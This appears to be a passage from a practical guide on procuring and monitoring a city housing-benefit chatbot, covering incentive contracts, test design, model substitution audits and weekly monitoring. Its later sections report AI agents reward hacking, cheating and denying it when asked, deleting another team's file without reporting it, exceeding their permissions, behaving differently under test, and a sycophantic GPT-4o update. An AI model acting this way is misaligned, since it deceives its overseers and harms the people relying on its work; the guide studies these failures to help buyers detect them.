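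The city can work out what a better test would save. Let g₁ and g₀ be the chances that careful and careless work produce a good chatbot, α the supplier's risk (that a good chatbot fails) and β the buyer's risk (that a bad one passes). Then

p₁ − p₀ = (g₁ − g₀) × (1 − α − β)

Suppose careful work produces a good chatbot 80% of the time and careless work 30% of the time. A test that wrongly fails 20% of good chatbots and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones then requires a bonus of $333,333. Cutting both error rates to 5% reduces the bonus to $222,222. A perfect test would reduce it only to $200,000, because careful suppliers sometimes fail and careless ones sometimes get lucky. Cutting the error rates to 5% is worth paying for, but going from there to a perfect test would need an enormous number of test cases for a much smaller saving.

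Unlimited retests would undo the benefit of the sharper test. A careless supplier allowed five independent attempts has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The smallest effective bonus then rises from $142,857 to about $305,000, nearly as much as under the blunt test.

In 2023 Eden Saig, Inbal Talgam-Cohen and Nir Rosenfeld studied contracts like this for a buyer who pays somebody else to train a classifier. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the contract that needs the smallest budget sets a pass mark and a payment for reaching it. When the trainer has only two possible levels of effort, finding that contract is the same mathematical problem as finding the statistical test that best distinguishes the two levels.

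A single pass mark creates practical problems that the mathematics leaves out. If one more mistake would cost the supplier $142,857, it will dispute every doubtful mark, putting great pressure on Ruth Adeyemi, who settles disputes for the city. A supplier with a good chatbot can also fail the test by chance and lose the bonus, and a small company may refuse to accept that risk without a higher fixed fee. The city could pay part of the bonus for each of the four tests, but the bonus would then depend less on the chatbot doing well on all of them.

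The city also has to guess c. If careful work really costs $120,000, a bonus of $142,857 is too small, and the city pays for effort it doesn't get. It should guess on the high side. Adding $10,000 to the guess raises the bonus by about $14,000 under the sharper test, compared with about $33,000 under the blunt test.

### Paying the supplier to keep the chatbot good

A bonus paid in full on the day of acceptance gives the supplier no reason to look after the chatbot afterwards, and the supplier could move it to a cheaper model and keep the difference. Language models are usually priced by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The buyer sees how many tokens it is charged for but often can't see which model produced them. In 2024, Saig, Ohad Einav and Talgam-Cohen proposed paying for generated text according to an automated quality score instead. Their contracts are designed to work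 even when the buyer doesn't know what each model costs the supplier to run. The score would have to be reliable, because if an automated judge favours long answers, the supplier will earn more by making the answers longer.

The housing office can apply the same idea with human markers by holding back part of the bonus. Suppose the contract has a fixed fee of $50,000 and a bonus of $145,000. The office pays $100,000 of the bonus on acceptance and the other $45,000 in 12 monthly instalments of $3,750. If the chatbot fails the acceptance test, the supplier gets none of the bonus, so the full $145,000 still gives it a reason to work carefully before the test. After acceptance, the office pays each instalment only if the chatbot still performs well.

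Caseworkers don't have to check every month. Marking 300 answers takes 25 hours and costs $1,250, or $15,000 a year if they do it monthly. Suppose instead that they check with probability q each month, that a check catches a chatbot that has got worse with probability d, and that it wrongly fails a good one with probability f. If a failed check costs the supplier an amount P, switching to the cheaper model doesn't pay as long as its monthly saving s satisfies

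s ≤ q × (d − f) × P

If the office checks one month in four, and its checks catch 80% of bad chatbots and wrongly fail 5% of good ones, the risk of losing a $3,750 instalment deters the supplier from switching to a cheaper model that saves it up to about $703 a month. The checks cost $3,750 a year on average, a quarter of the cost of monthly ones. If the cheaper model would save the supplier $2,000 a month, the office can raise the penalty for a failed check to three instalments, which deters switching for savings of up to about $2,109 a month.

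The supplier must not know which months the office will check. The office also needs to bind itself to the schedule, for instance by having the city's auditors draw the months by lot. Once the threat of a check keeps the supplier compliant, the checks will mostly find nothing, and a busy manager will be tempted to skip them. The supplier may notice, and then the threat will no longer deter it.

The economist Robert Townsend showed in 1979 that a contract can also reduce checking by making it depend on what the other side reports. In his model of lending, the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't repay in full, since they are the ones who gain from lying. A supplier gains by overstating its accuracy, so the housing office should concentrate its checks on months when the supplier reports good results and claims its instalment. If the supplier admits that a month went badly, the city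 can withhold that instalment without running a test. The supplier should lose less for admitting a fault than for failing a check, perhaps one instalment instead of three, because otherwise it has little reason to be honest.

American courts may refuse to enforce a charge that looks like a punishment and bears no relation to the buyer's loss. An instalment the supplier earns by passing a check is usually safer than a fine for failing one, but the city's lawyer should review the wording, particularly if one failed check costs the supplier three instalments.

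Some services are too open-ended for a monthly pass mark. The city might later want an assistant that helps tenants with whatever problem they bring, where no two conversations have the same right answer. It can still use the prospect of renewal to encourage careful work. Suppose renewal would bring the supplier $60,000 in profit, and the city would renew with a careful supplier 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. The prospect of renewal then makes careful work worth up to $24,000 to the supplier, far less than the $100,000 in the earlier example. Procurement rules often require a new competition, in which case the city can't promise renewal in advance. It can usually count a supplier's past performance in that competition if someone kept records.

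### What the bonus draws effort away from

Bonuses can also make a chatbot worse in ways nobody measures. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer can do better by paying a fixed wage with no bonus.

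Suppose the housing chatbot's supplier has 40 working days left before the acceptance test. With a $145,000 bonus for passing, a day spent reducing mistakes about income is worth $1,450, because it raises the chance of passing by one percentage point. A day spent making the Spanish answers easier to read earns perhaps $200 in goodwill, because none of the four tests measures readability. The supplier will spend all 40 days on income, even if clearer Spanish would help tenants more. A smaller bonus might not help, because the supplier might then not do the extra work.

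The office could measure readability by asking Spanish-speaking tenants to explain the chatbot's answers in their own words, but each new pass mark raises the chance that a good chatbot fails one by bad luck. It could instead list four such qualities in the contract and pick one at random each quarter to check and pay for. The supplier would have to attend to all four, but because each would count only one time in four, the payment for it would have to be four times as large to give the same incentive.

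Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one party and the rest to another. The city could pay the supplier a bonus for stating the rules correctly and hire a translator by the day to improve the Spanish. Her pay wouldn't depend on the accuracy score, so the bonus would give her no reason to neglect clarity. The contract should explicitly require the supplier to use her wording, since a rewritten answer might lower its accuracy score.

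## Why a system can pass and still misbehave

Suppose the housing chatbot has passed all four of its tests, with only five mistakes on the 521 ordinary questions. Suppose also that the supplier was honest and the result was not due to luck. Some tenants may still regularly get wrong answers, because the result only covers questions like those in the test and faults the markers were looking for.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

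D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out to explain why trained systems that do well in tests often do badly in use. They blame many of these failures on underspecification. The training data and the test leave room for many systems that score equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and accidents of training decide which one the developer gets. (A buyer's instructions can be underspecified too, but here the gap is in the data and the test.)

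They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. In the first weeks, almost everybody can still catch the disease, and infections grow at the rate

β − 1/L

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and L is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early figures reveal this rate but not β and L separately. If the rate is 0.2, β could be 0.3 and L ten days, or β could be 0.7 and L two days. In the first case, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%. Collecting more early figures would not help, because both versions fit them equally well.

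The savings limit can cause the same problem. If every tenant in the test is single, a chatbot that counts a partner's savings will get the same score as one that ignores them.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a typical spread of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures it averaged 19.7%, with a typical spread of 2.4 points. Scores on ordinary pictures barely predicted which classifiers would do best on pixelated ones. A larger type of model, first trained on far more pictures, did better on both, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

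The researchers found similar differences in software that handles text. They made 100 versions of a program that rates how similar two sentences are, and all matched human ratings about equally well. They had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". In some versions, the ratings closely followed the share of women who actually work in each profession (a correlation of 0.7), and in others only loosely (0.3). A buyer who saw only the ordinary test scores could not have known how strongly her version relied on gender.

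These models are old and much smaller than the one behind a chatbot, and buyers never see 50 copies of the same product. Chance also explains some of the variation. Ten identically trained classifiers of skin conditions differed in accuracy by skin type, but the differences looked systematic for only one of the four types the researchers analysed. The general argument doesn't depend on model size, though, because something other than the test must determine any behaviour the test doesn't check.

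If the housing office can still use the losing company's chatbot from the trial, it can look for this problem by searching for contradictions, as the New York auditors did. It asks both chatbots the same 100 unusual questions and counts how often their decisions conflict. At least one chatbot is wrong in each conflict, so if they disagree on 30 of 100 questions about lodgers, they average at least 15 mistakes each. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because both companies may rent the same model, and their chatbots could then make the same mistakes.

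D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that an ordinary test does not guarantee. The office's severe cases and reworded questions already test some of these behaviours, but only the ones somebody thought to include.

### Tests that differ from real use

Sometimes every version of a system fails in the same way, because all of them learned something that is true only in the training and test data. D'Amour and colleagues describe software for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink was an excellent clue in the training pictures. In real use, the software would help make the diagnosis, so there would be no ink yet. To fix this, the developers would need pictures without ink, because another copy trained on the same pictures would have the same problem.

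The housing office could make a similar mistake when it turns closed claims into test questions. A caseworker's file might say that a tenant has "irregular earnings and a lodger", where the tenant might write, "my hours go up and down and my cousin gives me a bit for the spare room". The hardest part of the question is recognising which rules apply, and the caseworker's wording already reflects that step. A chatbot could answer every question taken from the files and still fail with tenants, so here too the office should use tenants' original messages.

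Systems that perform similarly on a test can also behave differently on new equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but markedly different ones for the new type.

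A change in the population can have the same effect. The researchers used data from mostly British people to make 1,000 versions of a score that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes. All the versions were about equally accurate on other British people. Their accuracy varied far more on people outside that group and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the British group (a correlation of 0.135), so choosing the version that tested best on British people would hardly have helped anyone else.

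A good result on randomly held-back cases therefore only supports a promise about average performance on future cases from the same source. Suppose the office took all its ordinary test questions from emails, but one tenant in ten will dictate questions into a phone that often gets words wrong. If the chatbot answers 99% of typed questions correctly and 75% of dictated ones, it will score about 99% in the test and be accepted, but score 96.6% in use, short of the promised 97%.

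A supervised trial would reveal this before the city pays. For two weeks, the office sends a random share of real enquiries to the chatbot, and a caseworker checks each answer before the tenant sees it. In 300 enquiries she should find about ten mistakes, seven or eight of them in answers to dictated questions. A random sample of real enquiries can also reveal problems that nobody would have thought to include in a list of unusual cases. Tenants' habits may still change after the launch.

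### Written rules that models break

A supplier may agree to a rule, put it in the chatbot's instructions and still deliver a chatbot that sometimes breaks it. Large AI developers have a similar problem with the rules they publish for their own models. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked how well models followed those rules.

The researchers took 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as OpenAI's rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 generated situations to test each rule, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule and gave all 2,360 to 16 models from six developers. An AI judge decided whether each answer followed the rule.

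In the main measure, each developer's judge scored that developer's model against the developer's own rules, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy its own judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about an earlier research chatbot, so its score is weaker evidence that it broke a promise.

These percentages do not measure how often the models break rules in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, and the models are now old. Twenty prompts are also too few to estimate precisely how often a model breaks any single rule. Even a perfect score on 20 independent prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

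The AI judges can also read a rule too literally. One OpenAI rule says that a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but should give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked this as a breach, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it. Average scores from three developers' judges were close to the main results, but all three judges could make the same mistake.

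The housing office might require the chatbot to discuss only housing benefit. If a tenant then writes that she will be on the street tonight, and the chatbot gives her the number of the emergency shelter, an automated judge would probably record a breach, but a caseworker would welcome the answer. Caseworkers should therefore read a sample of the reported breaches before the office complains to the supplier, because some will result from faults in the office's own rules.

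A rented model's default behavior may also conflict with the buyer's rules. Under OpenAI's rules, refusals should be short and free of preaching. The GPT models generally followed that rule. Anthropic's models often gave long refusals with commentary, although they followed OpenAI's rules better overall than the GPT models did. If the office wants every refusal to explain where the tenant can get help, it should test that rule with more cases than usual, since the developer may have trained the model to keep refusals short.

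### Passing the check without doing the job

The city might later use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to process tenants' reports of changed income. If the city counts an empty queue as success, the agent could close every report without recalculating any benefits. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It can start in training, where a shortcut that passes an automatic check earns the same reward as doing the task properly.

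Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents based on 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The highest rates in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

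| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8% to 62.8%, so a buyer who is told only that a supplier uses "a Google model" can't tell where in that range it falls. Small differences mean little because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal puts the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%.

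The buyer should also know who runs the tracker. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also heads the committee with the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, as Сизов reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). OpenAI's model ranked first on the tracker. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. These ties do not show that the results are wrong. Gray Swan publishes its data, though it keeps the test tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. A buyer with a lot at stake should still look for a second source.

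Cheating matters even if the chatbot only answers questions, because the supplier may use AI agents to build it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

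The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A supplier that catches its agents cheating should therefore replace them with fresh agents and remove the cheat from the shared record.

The old questions that the housing office hands over for practice are visible tests in this sense. An agent could make the chatbot pass them by storing the 200 answers, without making it any better at applying the rules. The chatbot would then score nearly 100% on the practice questions and much lower on the secret ones. The office would notice this gap if it had both scores, which is a good reason to ask for the practice score before the acceptance test.

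Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in how it does its work. Efroni notes that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting this kind of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* addresses the problem by building a shortcut into each task and having a program record whether the agent takes it. In a test of the income agent, the city could include a command that closes a report without a recalculation and count how often the agent uses it. This catches only the planted shortcut, so someone still has to review a few completed cases from start to finish.

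### Exceeding permission to finish the job

An agent can also do exactly what it was asked while using information or tools it had no permission to use. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this with 648 tasks. Each task could be completed within the agent's permissions but also offered a tempting shortcut outside them. In one example, an agent has to write a follow-up email and already has the contact's details, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the email.

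Researchers ran 13 models and recorded whether each run completed the task and whether it exceeded its permissions. Four of the models show that a system can complete a task and still exceed its permissions.

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its permissions | Completed it within its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
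| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

A buyer who counted all completed tasks would rank Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost ten points above Ministral 3 14B, but counting only tasks completed within the permissions would put Ministral ahead by almost 23 points. Llama 4 Maverick rarely exceeded its permissions, but mostly because it got little done.

The shortcuts were usually unnecessary. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without exceeding its permissions. Agents made to plan before acting overstepped less, but they completed far fewer tasks properly.

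Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, and its rates are surely higher than those in ordinary work. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut. The two models used in these trial runs were also among the 13 tested, and one of them had the highest rate (60.5%). People checked 20 of the tasks and found that only 70% had a workable permitted route and only 70% had valid success criteria. The permissions also depended partly on unwritten professional norms, which a buyer could not easily enforce against a supplier.

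A housing office could not see the fault in the assistant's answers. Suppose a tenant asks when her next payment is due, and the assistant opens her former partner's claim to check whether they still share an address. If it then gives the right date, a caseworker who marks only the answer will pass it. To catch the fault, the caseworker would have to read the record of which files the assistant opened. The office can also avoid much of the risk by giving the assistant access to only one tenant's file at a time. The housing chatbot doesn't need claim files to explain the rules, so the city should not connect it to them.

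### When the test itself changes the behaviour

The statistics of an acceptance test are valid only if the chatbot treats a test question as it would treat the same question from a tenant. If it does not, a perfect score on 299 cases puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for conversations that look like tests. Running 3,000 more cases would make that estimate more precise, but it would not show how often the chatbot fails with tenants. The chatbot may treat the two differently for an innocent reason, such as a difference between the developer interface and the website.

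*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five advanced models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, so a buyer cannot rely on asking a system whether it followed the rules. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model took forbidden actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's first place on the cheating tracker, which involved a later model and different tasks, therefore doesn't establish how its models behave elsewhere.

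Outside testing alone cannot rule out behaviour that a system deliberately hides. A chatbot that explains savings limits is much more likely to fail for ordinary reasons, such as unfamiliar wording. The office can reduce both risks by having caseworkers mark a random sample of real, finished conversations and by limiting what the system can access. Better evidence about hidden behaviour would have to come from people who can study the model's training and inner workings, which neither the city nor a supplier that rents the model can do.

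### Which gaps more test cases would close

If the chatbot breaks a known rule once in 50 answers, the office can measure that rate more precisely by asking more questions. Most of the other gaps will remain no matter how many similar questions it adds.

| Gap | Would more cases of the same kind close it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sometimes breaks a rule that the test covers. | Yes, once there are enough cases to measure the rate | A larger test, with caseworkers checking the reported breaches |
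| Equal scores conceal different behaviour. | No | New kinds of case, and comparing two chatbots' answers |
| Real questions differ from test questions. | No | A supervised trial with real enquiries |
| An agent satisfies the check without doing the job. | No, if the check looks only at the result | Secret questions, planted shortcuts and following some cases from start to finish |
| An agent exceeds its permissions. | No, if people mark only the answers | Records of its actions, and less access |
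| The system behaves differently when tested. | No | Random checks of real conversations, which cannot settle the question completely |

This affects how the office should spend its time. With 40 more hours, caseworkers could write and mark another 160 questions from the same emails. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the extra questions would reduce the margin of error from about 0.85 to 0.75 percentage points. Caseworkers could instead spend 15 hours on 60 unusual cases, 15 checking answers to 180 real enquiries, and ten reading records of what the chatbot looked up. If one tenant in ten dictates questions and the chatbot gets a quarter of those wrong, there is about a 99% chance that the 180 enquiries include at least one such mistake.

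## Checking that the accepted system is still the one running

Suppose the housing chatbot passes its acceptance test in March and goes live on the city's website. By September it may be giving different answers, because the test covered one version of the chatbot, with that month's instructions, web pages and questions. Four kinds of change can make the result out of date:

- The supplier updates the model, or the model's developer retires it.
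- The supplier, or a company it buys from, serves a different model from the one it named.
- Somebody edits the chatbot's instructions or the benefits pages it reads.
- Tenants start asking different questions, or the benefit rules change.

### An update that passed its developer's tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

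Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery. None of the release tests measured flattery either, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company released the new version because of the users' reactions.

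OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. The training therefore rewarded users' approval, and the company also relied on that approval to judge the result, so the trial with users was unlikely to reveal the fault. Other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

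The company expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the name stayed GPT-4o throughout, so users could not tell which version they had. A similar update to the housing chatbot might make it start giving in to tenants who write "just tell me yes or no", and its approval ratings could rise as a result.

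### When a developer retires the model

Developers also withdraw old models. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail. On 23 November 2026, for example, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Microsoft schedules models it hosts to retire 18 months after launch, but may retire them sooner if it finds a security or compliance problem.

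The same model can have different retirement dates on different cloud platforms. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own interface, but the housing office buys from a supplier and would get no email. The office should ask the supplier which platform the system runs on and look up the model's retirement date for that platform itself.

Sixty days is enough time to test a replacement if the questions are ready, since marking 521 answers takes about 43 hours. A parallel-access term like the one in the GSA clause would let the office test the new model while the old one still runs. The office should keep its questions and marks in its own files, because testing tools are also discontinued. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026.

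A replacement may also lack settings that the supplier relied on. Anthropic's newer models don't allow changes to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A supplier that had lowered it to make answers more consistent would need another method, and the office would need to ask some questions more than once to check whether the answers are still consistent.

### Finding out which model is answering

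Even a model name with a date in it may not refer to a single fixed configuration. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names and recorded a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind each answer. Across 69,600 answers, each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even for the most stable dated version, the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of answers. Some of this variation may come from hardware or software differences that don't affect the answers, so a buyer can't tell from the codes whether the system's behaviour changed or stayed the same.

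A provider can also save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it named. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to detect this. The hardest substitute to detect was a quantized copy, which is the same model with its numbers stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

Programs trained to recognise a model's writing could not tell quantized copies from originals any better than guessing. Scores on public tests were also too close to help. On one general-knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and an instruction to claim another identity usually worked. A statistical comparison of answers did better for some larger models, but failed if the provider used a different model for only a fifth of the answers.

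The strongest software method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each word with those from a copy of the genuine model. But the tester needs such a copy, and many providers don't reveal the probabilities.

Newer audits are much better at detecting a switch to a completely different model. When asked to choose a number, letter or colour at random, models choose some answers more often than others. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five such questions, asked 50 times each, and compares the pattern of choices with the official model's. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts so obscure that the named model can only just answer them. That model gives some wrong answers consistently, and other models rarely repeat all the same mistakes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured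 how often two older tests were wrong on services whose true model was known.

| Test | Results when the true model was known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite choices (Miao and colleagues) | More than 99.5% of decisions correct for each of four models studied closely | A change in the model's instructions can set it off. |
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | Caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 honest cases | It cannot detect a provider that recognises every test question. |
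| Replies to a few set questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases | A provider can easily recognise the questions. |
| Statistical comparison of answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Missed 18.7% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest cases | Similar models can pass. |

The newer tests are cheap. An audit using Miao and colleagues' test costs less than five cents for the models they priced, and one using Fang and colleagues' test costs about 67 cents even for GPT-6 Astra. But a test that raises no false alarms in 16 cases where the provider was honest could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

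In real use, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms that resell access to models. Zhang and colleagues examined 24 services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed the identity test. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. These markets attract customers who want a discount or live where the developer doesn't sell, so the results are weak evidence about a supplier that rents directly from the developer.

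If substitution is rare, most accusations will be wrong. Suppose one supplier in 50 substitutes a model, and a buyer's test misses 5% of substitutions and wrongly flags 3% of honest suppliers. About six in ten flagged suppliers will be honest. The housing office should therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to ask for an explanation.

The office could not easily run these audits through the city's website, because a housing chatbot should decline when asked to pick a colour. The supplier would have to let the office send questions directly to the rented model, and the office would have to trust that tenants get the same model. The office can also ask the supplier for its monthly invoice from the developer, which is cruder evidence but lets anybody see which model the supplier paid for and how much it used.

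### What hardware and cryptographic proofs add

Hardware attestation provides evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting the model's answers. A special processor runs the model in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying the software and model inside. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small model on one graphics processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 2.9% less text per second, and the wait for the first word rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The provider has to set up the system, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

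A cryptographic proof is data that lets anyone check a calculation without repeating it or seeing the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but creating one takes the provider a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of the fairly small Llama 2 7B. The paper's method takes milliseconds but relies on weaker assumptions.

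Another way to reduce the computation needed is to prove only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses sampling, and took 450 seconds on a graphics processor to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as using a cheaper model, would affect nearly all of the calculation and be caught. Lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

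Attestation and proofs can establish which model ran, but not whether it behaves well. If the benefits page still gives the old 30-day deadline, a perfect proof would only confirm that the accepted model gave a tenant that deadline. The proof would still be useful alongside the acceptance test, because the office would know that tenants were getting the model it had tested. For an office with little money, though, retesting is probably a better investment, since it can reveal a harmful change whatever the cause.

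### A monitoring routine for the housing chatbot

1. **Repeat the same 50 questions every week.** The contract already requires the supplier to ask these and send all the answers. Because the questions stay the same, a clerk can compare each answer with last week's and pass any change in meaning to a caseworker. The set should also cover requirements that the chatbot's instructions leave out, and include a few conversations in which the tenant presses for an answer. A good score is weak evidence, because the supplier knows the questions, but a sudden change is worth investigating.

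2. **Ask new questions every quarter.** Caseworkers turn 100 recent enquiries into test questions, add some severe cases, and keep them from the supplier until they have finished. A much lower score than on the weekly questions suggests tuning.

3. **Mark 25 real conversations every week.** The office draws them at random and tells tenants that staff may read their conversations. Marking takes about two hours a week and costs roughly $5,400 a year. Caseworkers mark the answers against the rules now in force, so they can also catch a page that nobody updated. They record the cause of each mistake.

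4. **Give tenants a way to complain, and look for the ones who won't.** A link under each answer sends the conversation to a caseworker. Wrongly refused tenants will rarely use it, so the chatbot should offer everyone it turns away a free check by a caseworker. When somebody reports a change in income late, staff should ask where he got the deadline.

5. **Decide in advance when to stop.** If the chatbot wrongly turns away an eligible tenant, a caseworker asks it ten similar questions the same day. If it makes the mistake again, the office has the supplier send that subject to staff. If the supplier has changed the model without notice, or the weekly marks raise an alarm, all eligibility questions go to staff until the chatbot passes a new test. The head of the office can order this without the supplier's agreement.

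The supplier also sends the office a dated copy of the chatbot's instructions whenever it changes them, and an ordinary word processor can highlight the differences. Any caseworker who thinks the answers have become odd can ask for 30 extra cases. The caseworker doesn't have to prove it first, because people can notice things that measurements do not detect, as OpenAI's testers did.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

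Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers exactly 3% of the time, the promised rate. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would raise an alarm if caseworkers found three or more mistakes among the week's 25 answers, which would happen by chance in 3.8% of weeks. The office should expect about two false alarms a year, with an 87% chance of at least one, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

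Adding each week's answers to the earlier ones and testing the total doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary test limits the chance of a false alarm only for one look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. If the office looks every week and acts as soon as the result is bad enough, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Wald's method for stopping an acceptance test early allows repeated looks, but it ends once the office accepts or rejects the chatbot, while monitoring has no planned end.

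Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, use a test that remains valid no matter when someone stops. They want it to decide whether an AI provider gets paid when the customer may leave at any time, but it also works for monitoring. The office imagines that it has $1 and bets against the supplier's promise that 97% of answers are correct. After each answer, its money changes from E to

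E × (1 + λ × (0.97 − s))

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The office chooses λ, the size of the bet, before it marks the answer. Keeping λ between 0 and about 33 ensures that the money never becomes negative. With λ = 2, a correct answer multiplies the money by 0.94 and a wrong one by 2.94.

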